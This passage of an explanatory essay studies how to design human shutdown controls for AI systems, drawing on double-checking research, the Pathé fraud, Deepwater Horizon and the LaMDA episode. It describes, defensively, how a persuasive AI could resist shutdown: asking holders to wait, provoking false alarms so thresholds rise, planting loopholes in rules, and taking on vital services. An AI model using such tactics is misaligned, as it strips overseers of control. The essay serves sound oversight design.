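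Honest people can also fail to check each other properly. Many hospitals require a second nurse to confirm a medicine before the first gives it. *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed the research and found too little evidence to say that the practice lowers error rates. Few of the studies established whether the second nurse checked independently.

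*Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) is an observational study of nurses in a children's hospital. In the great majority of compulsory double-checks, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, and compulsory double-checking was not associated with significantly fewer errors. A holder of a shutdown control who says "it's only the backup again, can you confirm?" could influence the second holder in the same way.

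Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warns that adding guards to a nuclear facility can make it less secure. He gives three reasons, all of which could apply to the people who hold AI shutdown controls.

- **Common-mode error**, his name for common-cause failure, includes the harm an added safeguard can itself do. Institutional Investor's *Fail-Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* summarises his example of a bodyguard. Each new guard adds protection, but also another chance that one of the guards is an infiltrator.
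- **Social shirking** means that people make less effort because they expect others to do the job. Spare engines don't relax when someone installs another engine, but a holder may skim the logs if two colleagues are reading them.
- **Overcompensation** means taking greater risks because the system seems safer. A company with three holders might feel able to give its AI system access that it would never have allowed with one.

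In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simplified security system, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. A simulation can show that the reasoning is consistent, but not how strong the effects are in practice.

Bunn accepts that guards affect each other's performance, but shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumed amount of shirking. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compares this with models that assume smaller reductions, in which each added guard multiplies individual effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, calculated from these assumptions.

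| Guards | Minus 15 points each time | Times 0.85 each time | Times 0.95 each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considers the multiplying models more plausible, since organisations around the world protect facilities with large numbers of guards. But he notes that nobody has published data on how strong these effects are. A second guard helps in all three models, and the first few additions bring most of the benefit. That suggests having two to four people hold the shutdown controls, though the models don't account for an argument that could persuade all of them.

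Bunn also objects to calling a guard force either effective or ineffective, because a force that can defeat three attackers may be helpless against ten. Nuclear regulators therefore specify the attack a site must defeat and test its guards with mock attackers. A company could do the same for persuasion. It might require holders to withstand an AI system that can write to all of them at once and alter the main dashboard, then run drills with the whole group. Drilling holders one at a time will not reveal whether they shirk or persuade each other when they decide together.

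### Two executives at Pathé

In March 2018, fraudsters deceived the two most senior executives of Pathé's Dutch cinema company together. An Amsterdam court set out the emails in an employment ruling that October. *Details of Pathé Nederland's €19.2M Loss to "CEO-fraud" Revealed* (Von Sychowski, 2018) recounts them for film industry readers.

On 8 March the managing director, Dertje Meijer, received an email that seemed to come from the chief executive of the French parent company. The sender asked whether the accounting firm KPMG had contacted her, and she passed the question on to the finance director, Edwin Slutter. In a second email, the sender said that Pathé was buying a company in Dubai and asked her to transfer €826,521. She was told to keep the purchase strictly confidential and to reply only to the chief executive's "personal" address.

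Meijer was surprised and asked whether this could go ahead without the supervisory board. The sender promised to handle it. She forwarded the message to Slutter with the comment "Strange, is it not?" The next day, a document arrived with the names and signatures of the chief executive and the family shareholders.

The fraudster then requested another €2,479,563, due on 13 March. Meijer asked to discuss it by telephone, but the fraudster replied that KPMG's standards did not allow that. Slutter, who also saw this exchange, called it a curious process and wrote that he had never experienced anything like it. The company paid anyway. By 27 March it had sent €19,244,304, and more than four fifths of the loss came after the second payment.

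Neither executive was an obvious victim. DutchNews.nl (2018) reported that Slutter had worked for years as an accountant at KPMG itself and that Meijer had run Amsterdam's port authority, though she had been at Pathé for less than a year. The court found no evidence that anyone at the company had taken part in the fraud or known of it, and concluded that a professional gang had won the executives' trust through "refined communication".

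Both had noticed that something was wrong. Security Management's *Ceo-fraude kostte Pathé 19 miljoen euro*, a Dutch trade report, stresses that they voiced their doubts to each other but kept paying. Perhaps each took the other's willingness to continue as a sign that the doubts were not serious. The emails don't prove this, but nothing in them suggests that either asked the other for a clear yes or no.

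A second person added little protection because all that either of them knew about the deal came from the fraudsters. Slutter learned of it from emails that Meijer forwarded, and both believed that the orders came from the head of the parent company. A call to the head office in Paris, on a number they already had, would probably have ended the fraud.

In practice, the Paris head office also ended the fraud. The Dutch company had made the later payments from a pool of cash belonging to its parent, and on 28 March head office began asking what the money was for. Staff there had not read the emails, but they could see the withdrawals and knew whether the French chief executive was buying a company in Dubai.

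The case shows that two experienced people can both fail, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Frauds that a second signatory stops immediately seldom reach a court or a newspaper, so famous cases make shared approval look less effective than it is.

### What makes a second holder count

An organisation can't make holders completely independent, but it can remove some of the causes that would sway them all at once. In the earlier example, the chance of such a cause was 0.1. If better arrangements cut that to 0.02 while each person's overall risk stayed at 0.2, the chance of blocking a stop that any one holder may order would fall from about 0.101 to 0.026. Adding two more holders would reduce it far less. Four conditions seem most important for reducing these shared causes.

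Each holder of the shutdown controls should receive evidence by a different route, and at least one should work from original logs that the AI cannot alter. At Pathé, the useful second opinion came from people who could see the finances but had not heard the story. Similarly, one holder could read the system's explanation while another never sees it, so that the second can still decide to stop the system if the explanation persuades the first.

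The two holders could have separate reporting lines, with one reporting to the security department or to the board. If both answer to the manager responsible for finishing the run, both have a reason to believe the alert is false. The same impostor could also deceive them both, as happened to Meijer and Slutter. Separate reporting lines are not enough on their own, though. Kerviel's trading assistant belonged to a separate division and still passed on Kerviel's explanations.

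Each holder should enter "stop" or "continue", with a reason, before seeing what the others think. If any one holder may stop the system, the first "stop" should take effect at once, and the holders can then discuss whether to restart. A lone dissenter then has no time to give in before the system stops. In Schikora's full-bribe game, counting every initial disagreement as a refusal would have cut corrupt deals by pairs of officials from 47% to about 24%, which only matches the level of single officials. Players might also have chosen differently if they had known their first choice was final.

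**Holders should not all rely on the same AI adviser.** Under time pressure, holders will want an AI model to summarise thousands of lines of logs. If they all use the same one, a mistake in its summary can mislead all of them, and so can a persuader that influences the adviser. An adviser built on the same model as the suspect system is a particularly bad choice, since the same arguments may influence its output. Models from different developers would be safer, but may still have learned similar habits from similar data. The simplest precaution is to have one holder who uses no AI during an alert, even if that person gets through only part of the evidence.

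The conditions conflict to some extent. People with completely separate information may disagree because each has seen only part of what happened, and a holder from outside the department will usually know less about the system. Discussion can correct honest mistakes but can also spread persuasion, so holders should record their judgments before discussing them. The company should keep these first votes so that it can see who changed their mind, and in which direction. If holders who first chose "stop" nearly always end up supporting a restart, somebody should examine the arguments that changed their minds.

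### Delay and staffing

Each additional person who must agree can also cause delay. Suppose that each of three holders independently has a 90% chance of answering an alert within five minutes. The chance that at least one answers in time is 99.9%, but it falls to 97.2% for at least two and 72.9% for all three. A company must also decide what the system does if too few people respond. Letting any one holder stop the system makes stopping it both faster and harder to prevent through persuasion.

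Letting any one holder stop a run leads to more unnecessary stops, even when nobody is trying to persuade the holders. Suppose that each of three holders would wrongly stop a harmless run in 5% of alerts, independently of the others. If any one of them can act alone, about 14% of harmless alerts end in a stop. If two must agree, fewer than 1% do. Managers who have lost several days of training because of one nervous colleague will reasonably want to require a second person to agree.

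A company can reduce the harm from mistaken stops, without requiring more people to agree to a stop, by making the first stop a pause. One holder pauses the run, then two or three others examine the evidence and decide whether to resume it. If the reviewers are available, a mistaken pause delays the run by about an hour. This works only if the system can pause safely, which a program controlling a chemical plant may not be able to do. For such a system, requiring two people for a full stop may be less dangerous than letting one person order it, with one person still able to cut the system's network access or reduce its permissions.

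Staffing is the harder constraint. Keeping one post filled for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people on 40-hour weeks, allowing for holidays, so three posts need about 15. Few companies have 15 people who can interpret an unusual log, and fewer still have 15 who don't all work with the system, report to the same manager and rely on the same tools. Bunn describes how expanding a guard force in a hurry can lead to overtired staff, shorter training and less careful background checks. A third holder recruited this way could add very little judgment, even though the system would have one more person to persuade.

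The company doesn't need most of these people if it sets different rules for stopping and restarting the system. Only one holder has to be on duty overnight, and that person can pause the system without anyone else's approval. A restart is seldom as urgent, so it can wait until two others have arrived at work, read the original logs and written down what they think.

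## Whether the system should stop or continue when no one acts

A holder who can pause a system alone may still fail to do so. On a night shift, that person may be busy, undecided or convinced that the alert can wait until morning. The default state is whether the system stops or continues if no holder acts, and it determines whether hesitation helps or hinders a persuader.

### What a persuader needs under each design

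A company can choose among three basic designs, or combine them.

| Design | If no holder acts | To keep the system running, a persuader must get people to | To cause an unneeded stop, a persuader must |
|---|---|---|---|
| It runs until someone stops it | It continues | Do nothing, or wait | Get one or more holders to order a stop |
| It runs only while holders renew permission | It stops when the permission expires | Approve every renewal | Get holders to let one renewal lapse |
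| It stops when a measurement crosses a threshold | It continues below the threshold and stops above it | Raise the threshold or grant an exception | Trip the sensor, or get the threshold lowered |

What a system does when no one acts may differ from what the written procedure says. OpenAI's 30-minute rule required a pause when there was doubt, but a person or a program still had to carry it out. When the automatic stop failed on 20 September, the run continued.

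OpenAI's later Control Room has two defaults. A technical failure stops every job, but if the staff do nothing, a job continues, because it keeps receiving permission unless a person or a monitor has marked it as terminated.

More than a century ago, railways adopted a safer default for when a driver received no signal. If a train stalled, its guard walked back and clipped small explosive charges to the rail, and the driver of the next train had to stop when one went off. Under the London rule book of 1898 that Perez quotes, the driver then had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

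### Why letting a system run can seem more innocent

Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over equal or lesser harm caused by acting. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, had people compare harmful acts and omissions in short scenarios with the same intentions, motives and consequences. In one, a tennis player thinks he can win only if his opponent is ill. He can recommend a dish that will make the opponent ill, or say nothing as the opponent orders it. Participants often rated harmful omissions as less immoral than harmful acts, and those who did tended to believe that omissions don't cause outcomes.

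Waiting seems less blameworthy to an engineer than stopping a run. An engineer who stops a harmless run is plainly to blame for the lost hours, but one who lets a dangerous run continue can tell themselves that the system caused the damage. A persuader who asks for ten more minutes is only asking the engineer to do nothing, and doesn't have to convince them that the alert is false.

The basic finding held up when Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, ran a preregistered replication of one of the original experiments with 313 people. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this as the only replication on record, with effects of at least 0.45 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.45 means that a randomly chosen rating of the act is harsher than a randomly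 chosen rating of the omission about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference, so many individual judgments still go the other way.

Researchers still disagree about how general omission bias is. Baron and Ritov's *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* discusses studies suggesting that people sometimes have the opposite bias and prefer to act. Other research suggests that some apparent omission bias is really a preference for whatever is normal. This distinction hardly matters for a persuader who wants a system to keep running, since continuing is usually both the omission and the normal choice. It matters more for the remedy, because requiring approval turns continuing into an act, but approval can itself become normal.

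What people consider normal can also change in the other direction. After the fatal escalator accident near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to press the stop button. Perez reports that when the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, it stopped within about two minutes, though one incident can't show that the campaign was the reason.

Participants in the experiments also judged imaginary characters who mostly had no special duty to act. Colleagues may judge a holder who fails to stop a dangerous system as harshly as one who did something harmful, because stopping it was the holder's job. It is therefore unknown how much of an advantage a persuader gains by asking for delay.

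### Whether renewal reverses the advantage

If the system's permission to run expires, a persuader can no longer keep it running by asking people to wait. Someone has to approve the next period under their own name, which should make them feel more responsible for what follows. Perez describes proposals to build this into processors, so that they stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator renews their authorisation. He points out that the benefit depends on who decides and on what evidence.

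Renewal also makes it harder for a persuader to keep the system running, because the persuader needs a "yes" every time. Suppose a system has a lasting fault, and each review independently has a 10% chance of revealing it. The chance that the fault goes unnoticed through 24 reviews is 0.9^24, or about 8%. But if the reviewers stop reading the evidence carefully and the chance of noticing the fault in each review falls to 1%, the chance that all 24 reviews miss it rises to about 79%.

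People are likely to approve renewals less carefully over time. According to research that Perez reviews, people become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely needs action. He also cites Ben Green's study of 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms, which concluded that the policies justify using algorithms by relying on checks that people can't perform. Nobody seems to have measured how carefully people approve AI runs after months of renewals. Sooner or later, a busy engineer will probably also write a script that approves renewals automatically, and the system will then continue by default again.

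Longer intervals between renewals give reviewers more to examine and make them less likely to approve automatically, but they also let a dangerous system run longer before its permission expires. Holders therefore also need the power to stop the system before its next renewal.

A compromise is to require holders to approve continued operation only after an alert. An alert would start a countdown of perhaps ten minutes, after which the machinery would pause the system unless two holders had each recorded why they considered the alert false and which protected record they had checked. A persuader couldn't keep the system running after an alert just by getting holders to delay, and holders wouldn't have to approve hundreds of uneventful periods. This protection works only if the monitor raises an alert.

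### The pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon

A requirement for positive evidence can also fail because people accept the wrong evidence. On 20 April 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Heavy drilling mud was holding back the oil and gas. The crew planned to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater, which would leave the cement at the bottom as the only barrier inside the well.

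A negative pressure test shows whether the cement in a well will hold. The crew removes some of the weight from the well, releases the remaining pressure and watches. The well is sealed if the pressure stays at zero, but something is leaking in if it returns.

According to the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, the crew's first attempt to release the pressure in the drill pipe could not get it below 260 pounds per square inch, and it climbed back to 1,262. After they tightened a leaking seal and tried again, the pressure fell to zero but then rose to 773. After a third release it rose to 1,400, roughly what the oil and gas would have produced if the well had contained no cement.

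This reading did worry people. According to BP's witnesses, Jason Anderson, an experienced supervisor for the rig's owner, Transocean, attributed it to a "bladder effect". He said that heavy fluid above a rubber seal was pressing on it and raising the pressure below, and that this happened all the time. The driller apparently agreed. Every industry expert the investigators consulted said that no such effect exists. Even if it did, releasing the pressure would have removed it.

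The group then ran the test on another pipe, the kill line. Nothing flowed from it for 30 minutes, and they accepted this as a pass even though the drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi. Both pipes led to the same well, so the readings should have matched. Something had probably blocked the kill line, perhaps a thick fluid that BP had pumped in to separate the mud from the seawater. BP had made the fluid from leftover material designed to plug cracks, which saved the cost of disposing of it as hazardous waste.

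*Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016), by the Chemical Safety Board, a US agency that investigates industrial accidents, adds that the rig's pump delivered less seawater than the procedure assumed. Some of the thick fluid therefore stayed low enough in the well to clog the line. None of these decisions had seemed important at the time. That evening oil and gas burst onto the rig and exploded, killing 11 people and causing the largest offshore oil spill in American history.

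Several people could have stopped the work. By industry practice, BP's two well site leaders, Bob Kaluza and Don Vidrine, made the final decision on the test, and Transocean's crew could stop work if they recognised a safety concern. None of them appears to have called the engineers on shore for advice. Mark Hafle, a BP engineer in Houston, telephoned Vidrine shortly before 9 p.m. According to the National Commission, Vidrine mentioned problems with the test but said the team had resolved them. According to Quimbee's summary of the later court case, *In re Oil Spill by the Oil Rig Deepwater Horizon*, Hafle advised Vidrine that the test should not have counted as a success. In both accounts, the work continued.

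Nobody stopped the work partly because BP had given the rig no written criteria for passing the test and no instructions for what to do if it failed. Kaluza later said, "We didn't talk about what if the negative test fails." Transocean didn't train its crews to interpret the test either. The National Commission's investigators think people assumed the cement was sound and kept testing and explaining until the results seemed to fit. They also think a wish for consensus probably obscured who was responsible for the decision. Vidrine kept returning to the 1,400 psi reading for so long that the crew found it "humorous". An interim report by the National Academies noted that a change of key supervisors just before this stage of the work may also have contributed.

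None of the investigations shows that anyone intended to deceive the others. Anderson died in the disaster, and Kaluza was still defending the bladder effect a week later. The Department of Justice (2012), arguing against BP in court, called the test "the epitome of gross negligence", which means extreme carelessness, not deceit. The accounts of the conversation come from BP's side, and Transocean disputes them.

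Many people on the rig could each have ordered a stop, which suggests that giving individuals this power is not enough. The work was also supposed to continue only if the test succeeded, much like a system that needs renewed permission. But nobody had defined failure, so the group could treat each bad reading as a reason to investigate further, until they got one that allowed them to proceed. An AI system with a plausible theory might lead a group to the same decision more easily than a sincere colleague did with an implausible one.

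Investigators chose this case because it ended in disaster, so we can't use it to estimate how often people accept a bad explanation or how often they stop work. In testimony to Canadian members of parliament (openparliament.ca, 2011), a witness said that people regularly used stop-work authority, for reasons ranging from a hidden hazard to one person being unclear about the operation.

A company can set the missing criteria before anything goes wrong. For the pressure test, the rule could have been that any pressure returning in either pipe counted as a failure until someone found and removed the cause. For an AI system, the rule could be that an unexplained internet connection requires a pause, even if a second monitor shows nothing unusual. Holders could run more tests during the pause, but they could not keep choosing tests until one supported continuing.

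### Stopping without a human decision

Process plants often automate the first response to danger. As Perez explains, sensors can trigger valves that bring a plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a threshold, and the valves are commonly set up so that a loss of power has the same effect. Nobody has to interpret the reading in time. If a reading only sets off an alarm, people can still explain it away. Four workers died when a toxic gas escaped at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014. The control room received several alarms, but staff attributed them to a familiar and mostly harmless problem.

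Attackers also target automatic stops. In 2017, investigators found malicious software in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. The default of stopping the plant on a fault thus exposed the tampering.

The people who set the threshold or grant exceptions then become the main targets of persuasion. They may be easier to persuade than an engineer on duty, because they decide in ordinary meetings when nothing seems wrong. A system whose harmless activity trips the monitor every day could truthfully say that nine in ten alarms are false and suggest a higher threshold. Each increase might be sensible, but after five the monitor may no longer detect the activity it was meant to catch.

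Raising a threshold, like approving a restart, lets a system run when it would otherwise be stopped, so both should require the same number of holders to agree. Exceptions should expire, and nobody should be able to grant one while an alert is open. The AI system shouldn't write the case for a change or be the only source of figures on false alarms.

Triggers also work only for dangers that someone thought to measure. In a study that Perez cites, a simple monitor detected 94.7% of the cases in which an AI agent drifted across a safety limit, an average of 3.7 steps in advance. That is encouraging for accidental drift, but a system that had learned the threshold might stay just below it.

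Changing the default can also make people overconfident. On the Deepwater Horizon, the crew sent the rising oil and gas into a separator on the rig instead of overboard. Transocean now requires crews to set the equipment to the overboard route in advance, so that nobody has to choose it in an emergency. The Chemical Safety Board warns that this may create a false sense of security, because the equipment might have failed on either route.

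### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when legitimate authorities order their use, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never problem in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of who controls American nuclear weapons. He distinguished delegative control, which supports "always" by giving commanders in the field freedom to act, from assertive control, which supports "never" by keeping the decision with central authorities.

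People who hold a shutdown control must always be able to stop a dangerous system, but they should never stop a safe one. They must also be able to restart a safe system, but should never restart a dangerous one. A higher quorum makes both stopping and restarting harder, whether or not they are justified, so a single rule for both would suit one of them badly.

The case for letting one person stop a system but requiring several to approve a restart is partly that a dangerous system can do harm within minutes, while a restart can usually wait until people have read the logs. Colleagues can also reverse a mistaken pause the same morning, but if they mistakenly let the system run, they may be unable to recover files it has copied to outside computers. The evidence stops changing during a pause, so reviewers have a better chance of understanding it than an engineer who had ten minutes to decide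 whether to stop the system.

Aviation regulators treat grounding aircraft and letting them fly again very differently. The US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of its second crash and before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the ban in November 2020, but each aircraft still needed specified corrections before it could fly. The grounding order set no return date, so Perez describes the fleet as returning to service on proof that the risk was gone. A company could apply the same principle to an AI system by not counting a deadline or the drawbacks of waiting as evidence for restarting it.

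How strongly this favours easy stops depends on how much harm an unneeded stop does. If one alert in 50 is genuine, stopping at every alert is worthwhile only if a missed danger does more than 49 times as much harm as an unneeded stop. An hour's pause in a training run could easily meet that condition, but a sudden halt to a system that dispatches ambulances might not.

### When stopping does harm

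People who depend on an AI system can suffer badly from an unwarranted stop, even if the company that runs it loses little. A hospital, for example, may no longer have staff who can do the work by hand. The harm can also spread widely. After the Macondo disaster, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling, and when a court blocked the order, it issued a second one to the same effect. A legal scholar cited by Perez estimates that the halt eliminated roughly 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast, mostly among people who had nothing to do with the accident.

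Stopping a system may also be unsafe. In July 2013, firefighters put out a fire on a locomotive that was holding an oil train on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. They shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed. With the engine off, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Similarly, an AI agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave them unusable.

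These are good reasons to require a second person for a complete shutdown of such systems, and to let one holder take only smaller steps, such as switching users to an older model. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities be required to maintain a minimum service whenever an AI system stops. This would protect patients and customers, and would also weaken one of a persuader's best arguments, that people will suffer if the holder acts. If no tolerable fallback exists, stopping is the wrong default, and the company should ask whether it can safely use the system for that work.

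People will also misuse a stop that is easy to reach. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of the emergency alarm in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. On modern British trains, an alarm pulled between stations no longer brakes the train but alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. That reduces disruption but can leave passengers without a visible response. When smoke filled a London Underground carriage in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm and saw no response, and about 13 climbed out onto the track. A company that turns a holder's stop into a request for someone else's approval should at least ensure the holder gets an immediate answer.

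A persuasive system could make its own shutdown less likely by provoking false alarms that lead to disruptive stops. Suppose that one alert in ten is genuine. If the system causes 90 additional harmless alerts for every ten ordinary ones, only one in 100 is genuine, and holders who investigate them all will soon expect to find nothing. Managers may then raise the threshold or abolish the one-person stop, even if the system never argued for either change.

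The company can discourage this tactic by treating repeated alarms as a fault. After three unexplained alarms in a week, for instance, the system could stay paused until engineers had found the cause, even if each alarm had proved harmless. Provoking alarms would then do little to help a system keep running. But the rule would also let an attacker keep the system paused by causing just three alarms. The company would have to find out who or what was causing them before deciding whether to repair the system, replace the monitor or block the attacker.

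## When the argument against shutdown may be right

A system that argues against its own shutdown will sometimes be right, and a holder who ignores a sound argument can do serious harm. The main case for ignoring it anyway is that holders should follow a rule set in advance, whatever the system says.

### The case for following a rule

The argument rests on three premises:

- A holder cannot reliably tell sound arguments from unsound ones when the persuader is much better at arguing.
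- Wrongly leaving a dangerous system on does more harm than wrongly stopping a safe one.
- People who write a rule months before an alert are less exposed to the system's influence than a holder in the middle of one.

If these are true, a holder who follows the rule should do better over many alerts than one who judges each argument on its merits, although the rule will sometimes be wrong.

Skill at arguing makes an argument less informative. Suppose that one alert in ten is genuine, and that a system can find a convincing explanation for 95% of harmless alerts. If it is a weak persuader and can explain away only 20% of genuine ones, then after hearing a convincing explanation the holder should put the chance of danger at

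(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95), or about 2%.

If the AI can explain away 90% of genuine alerts, the chance of danger is still about 9.5%, almost the same as before it said anything. The holder may feel equally reassured in both cases.

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected to this kind of reasoning in 1956, arguing that it was mere "rule-worship" to keep a generally good rule when breaking it would do more good. His objection works if the holder knows that the case is an exception. But a skilled persuader can make the holder feel sure of that whether or not it is true, so the feeling is weak evidence. The objection still works when the holder knows about the exception from a source other than the persuader.

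### Whether the premises hold

Holders can judge some arguments well, because some claims are much easier to check than to invent, such as a mathematical proof that a computer verifies or an entry in a protected log. People can also learn to tell deceptive appeals from legitimate ones. The short lesson that Burke and colleagues tested reduced interest in fraudulent investments much more than in a legitimate one, though those offers were fixed texts that could not adapt to the reader. But a holder who has checked a claim should act on the result, and no longer needs to weigh the argument. A system can also present only true facts and leave out one that matters more. So the rule should specify in advance which facts can change the decision and who confirms them.

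Leaving a system on is probably worse than stopping it if the system is a training run that can pause for an hour, but this may not be true of a service that patients rely on. Defenders of rules can reply that the company should compare the two options separately for each system, while nobody is under pressure, and write a different rule for systems that are dangerous to stop.

An AI system can still influence a shutdown rule that is written early. It may help draft the company's safety documents, and it has months to influence the people who approve them. Suppose that 50 alerts should each lead to a stop. If the system has a 1% chance of talking the holder out of each stop, the chance that at least one dangerous run continues is about 39%. If holders follow a rule exactly, and the system has a 10% chance of getting a loophole into it, that chance is 10%. But the loophole would let all 50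 runs continue, so the average number of wrong decisions is five with the rule and 0.5 with the holder's judgment.

Rules are therefore most attractive when a single failure could be disastrous. They also have an advantage that this calculation omits. Outsiders can read a rule and try to break it before anyone relies on it, which they can't do with a conversation that hasn't happened yet, and the company can close a loophole after its first use. To keep this advantage, the company has to forbid changes to the rule during an alert and have people who don't work with the system review the rule.

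### A hospital that depends on the system

Suppose an AI system does many jobs for many customers. For one of them, a hospital, it watches the readings of intensive-care patients overnight and calls a nurse when someone gets worse. At 2.10 a.m. a monitor detects an unexplained connection to an outside computer. The holder prepares to stop the system, which correctly warns that stopping now will cut off the hospital and that the hospital's backup software is down for maintenance until 4 a.m.

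Suppose a hospital's AI system warns that shutting it down would endanger patients. Ignoring the warning puts patients at risk, but if the holder lets the system run because the warning sounds right, anyone who later wants to prevent a shutdown can use the same warning. A better rule would require the holder to consider the hospital's situation whether or not the system mentions it.

To prepare for this, the company keeps a register, which the AI system cannot edit, of services that people's safety depends on. For each service, the register lists a telephone number, the fallback and how long staff need to switch to it. Engineers also make sure that the patient monitoring can run without internet access or any connection to the system's other work.

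When the alert fires, the holder checks the register and immediately stops everything except the patient monitoring. A colleague who has not read the system's messages then phones the hospital's duty manager to ask whether staff can take over, and the answer determines the next step.

| What the hospital reports | What the holder does |
|---|---|
| Nurses can take over now | Stops the patient monitoring too |
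| Nurses need some time, up to an hour | Lets the separate monitoring run until then |
| Nobody can take over safely within an hour | Lets it run for an hour, while a senior doctor and a manager who has had no contact with the system decide what happens next |
| Nobody answers within ten minutes | Follows the instruction the hospital agreed to at its last drill |

The holder would take the same steps if the system had said nothing, or had lied about the backup. One test of any such rule is whether the holder would make the same decision after learning the facts from the register instead of from the AI. The system can still help by naming a dependent service that the register has missed. A colleague would check that with the customer, calling a number the system didn't supply, while the stop went ahead.

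If the hospital isn't on the register, patients could still suffer before anyone confirms the warning. If the monitoring can't run separately, the company has to choose between the danger of stopping it and the danger of leaving the system running. It should make that choice with the hospital when it signs the contract, rather than during an emergency. A system could also make itself harder to stop by taking on as many vital services as possible, or by disabling a backup just before it does something forbidden. Investigators should therefore find out when and why the backup failed, even if the planned maintenance seems to explain it.

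### Manipulation and sincere conviction

Some holders may oppose a shutdown because of what they believe about the system. In 2021, Google engineer Blake Lemoine began testing the company's LaMDA chatbot for hateful and discriminatory language. He came to believe that it was sentient. In a conversation he later published, LaMDA's replies described a deep fear of being turned off and compared shutdown to death. Google's executives looked into his claims and rejected them. He then sought a lawyer to represent LaMDA and contacted a congressional committee. Google put him on paid leave for breaking confidentiality. The Washington Post published his account in June 2022, and Google dismissed him in July.

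Nothing suggests that LaMDA was trying to recruit Blake Lemoine. In one question, he assumed that it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, so he may have prompted some of the answers that convinced him. He was plainly sincere, but people who have been manipulated are sincere too, so the sincerity of someone who holds a shutdown control can't show whether they have been manipulated.

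They differ in how the belief arose. A company could ask whether the holder believed it before working with the system, can support it with evidence from elsewhere, and still believes it after a few weeks away. None of these questions is decisive, because people legitimately learn things from their work, and some of Singapore's fraud victims remained convinced for months.

Research on espionage gives a reason to look at conduct instead. In a 2008 study for the US Defense Department, Katherine Herbig found that Americans who began spying after 1990 were more likely than earlier spies to act from divided loyalties, meaning attachment to another country or cause. About 80% of them received no payment. Ana Montes, a Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for about 16 years out of anger at American policy in Latin America. A fellow student who knew her views had introduced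 her to Cuban intelligence. Montes passed a polygraph in 1994 and said at her sentencing in 2002 that she had obeyed her conscience.

Montes formed her conviction herself, and other people found it and used it. An AI system could do the same with someone who holds its shutdown controls and already has doubts about switching it off, so it may not be possible to say clearly whether that person was convinced or manipulated. A company can still judge how people act on a belief without deciding where the belief came from. Lemoine argued his case to his managers and then in public, while Montes concealed hers from colleagues and passed on secrets.

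Holders who object to a rule should be able to say so and hand the decision to someone else without penalty, as in a temporary transfer of authority. They shouldn't stay on duty and quietly leave the system running.

### If the system has interests of its own

Few researchers accepted Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient, but researchers have no agreed test for whether an AI system has experiences. Whether any present or future system has interests that count morally is an open question, and people can write a shutdown rule without settling it.

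Engineers can reverse a pause, unlike a deletion, if they keep the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the record of its current work. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A promise like this gives a holder who worries about the system's interests less reason to refuse a pause, although it doesn't prove a pause is harmless.

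Moral standing wouldn't settle whether to shut a system down. Governments quarantine people who may carry a dangerous disease, even though those people have full rights. They can usually challenge the quarantine afterwards. Similarly, someone could represent the system's possible interests when reviewers consider restarting or deleting it. During the alert, however, any system, dangerous or not, could appeal to its moral standing, and the person holding the shutdown control couldn't check the argument.

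### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

A holder can also believe that AI should make more of society's important decisions, without being attached to a particular system. Mills (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, reports that some of Anthropic's staff agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems (*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Axios, 25 November). Supporters of the idea compare it with self-driving cars. They consider it irrational or even unethical to refuse to give AI control if it demonstrably prevents more disasters than people do.

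Mills also quoted public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei favoured letting AI decide in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and added that people would need time to get used to it. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes handing over governance to AI but sees clear benefits in letting it complete many tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its story (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

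Accounts of Amodei's reply differ. Castro reports that he pointed to earlier essays and interviews defending democratic oversight, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that readers can reasonably infer from his writing that he supports a handover.

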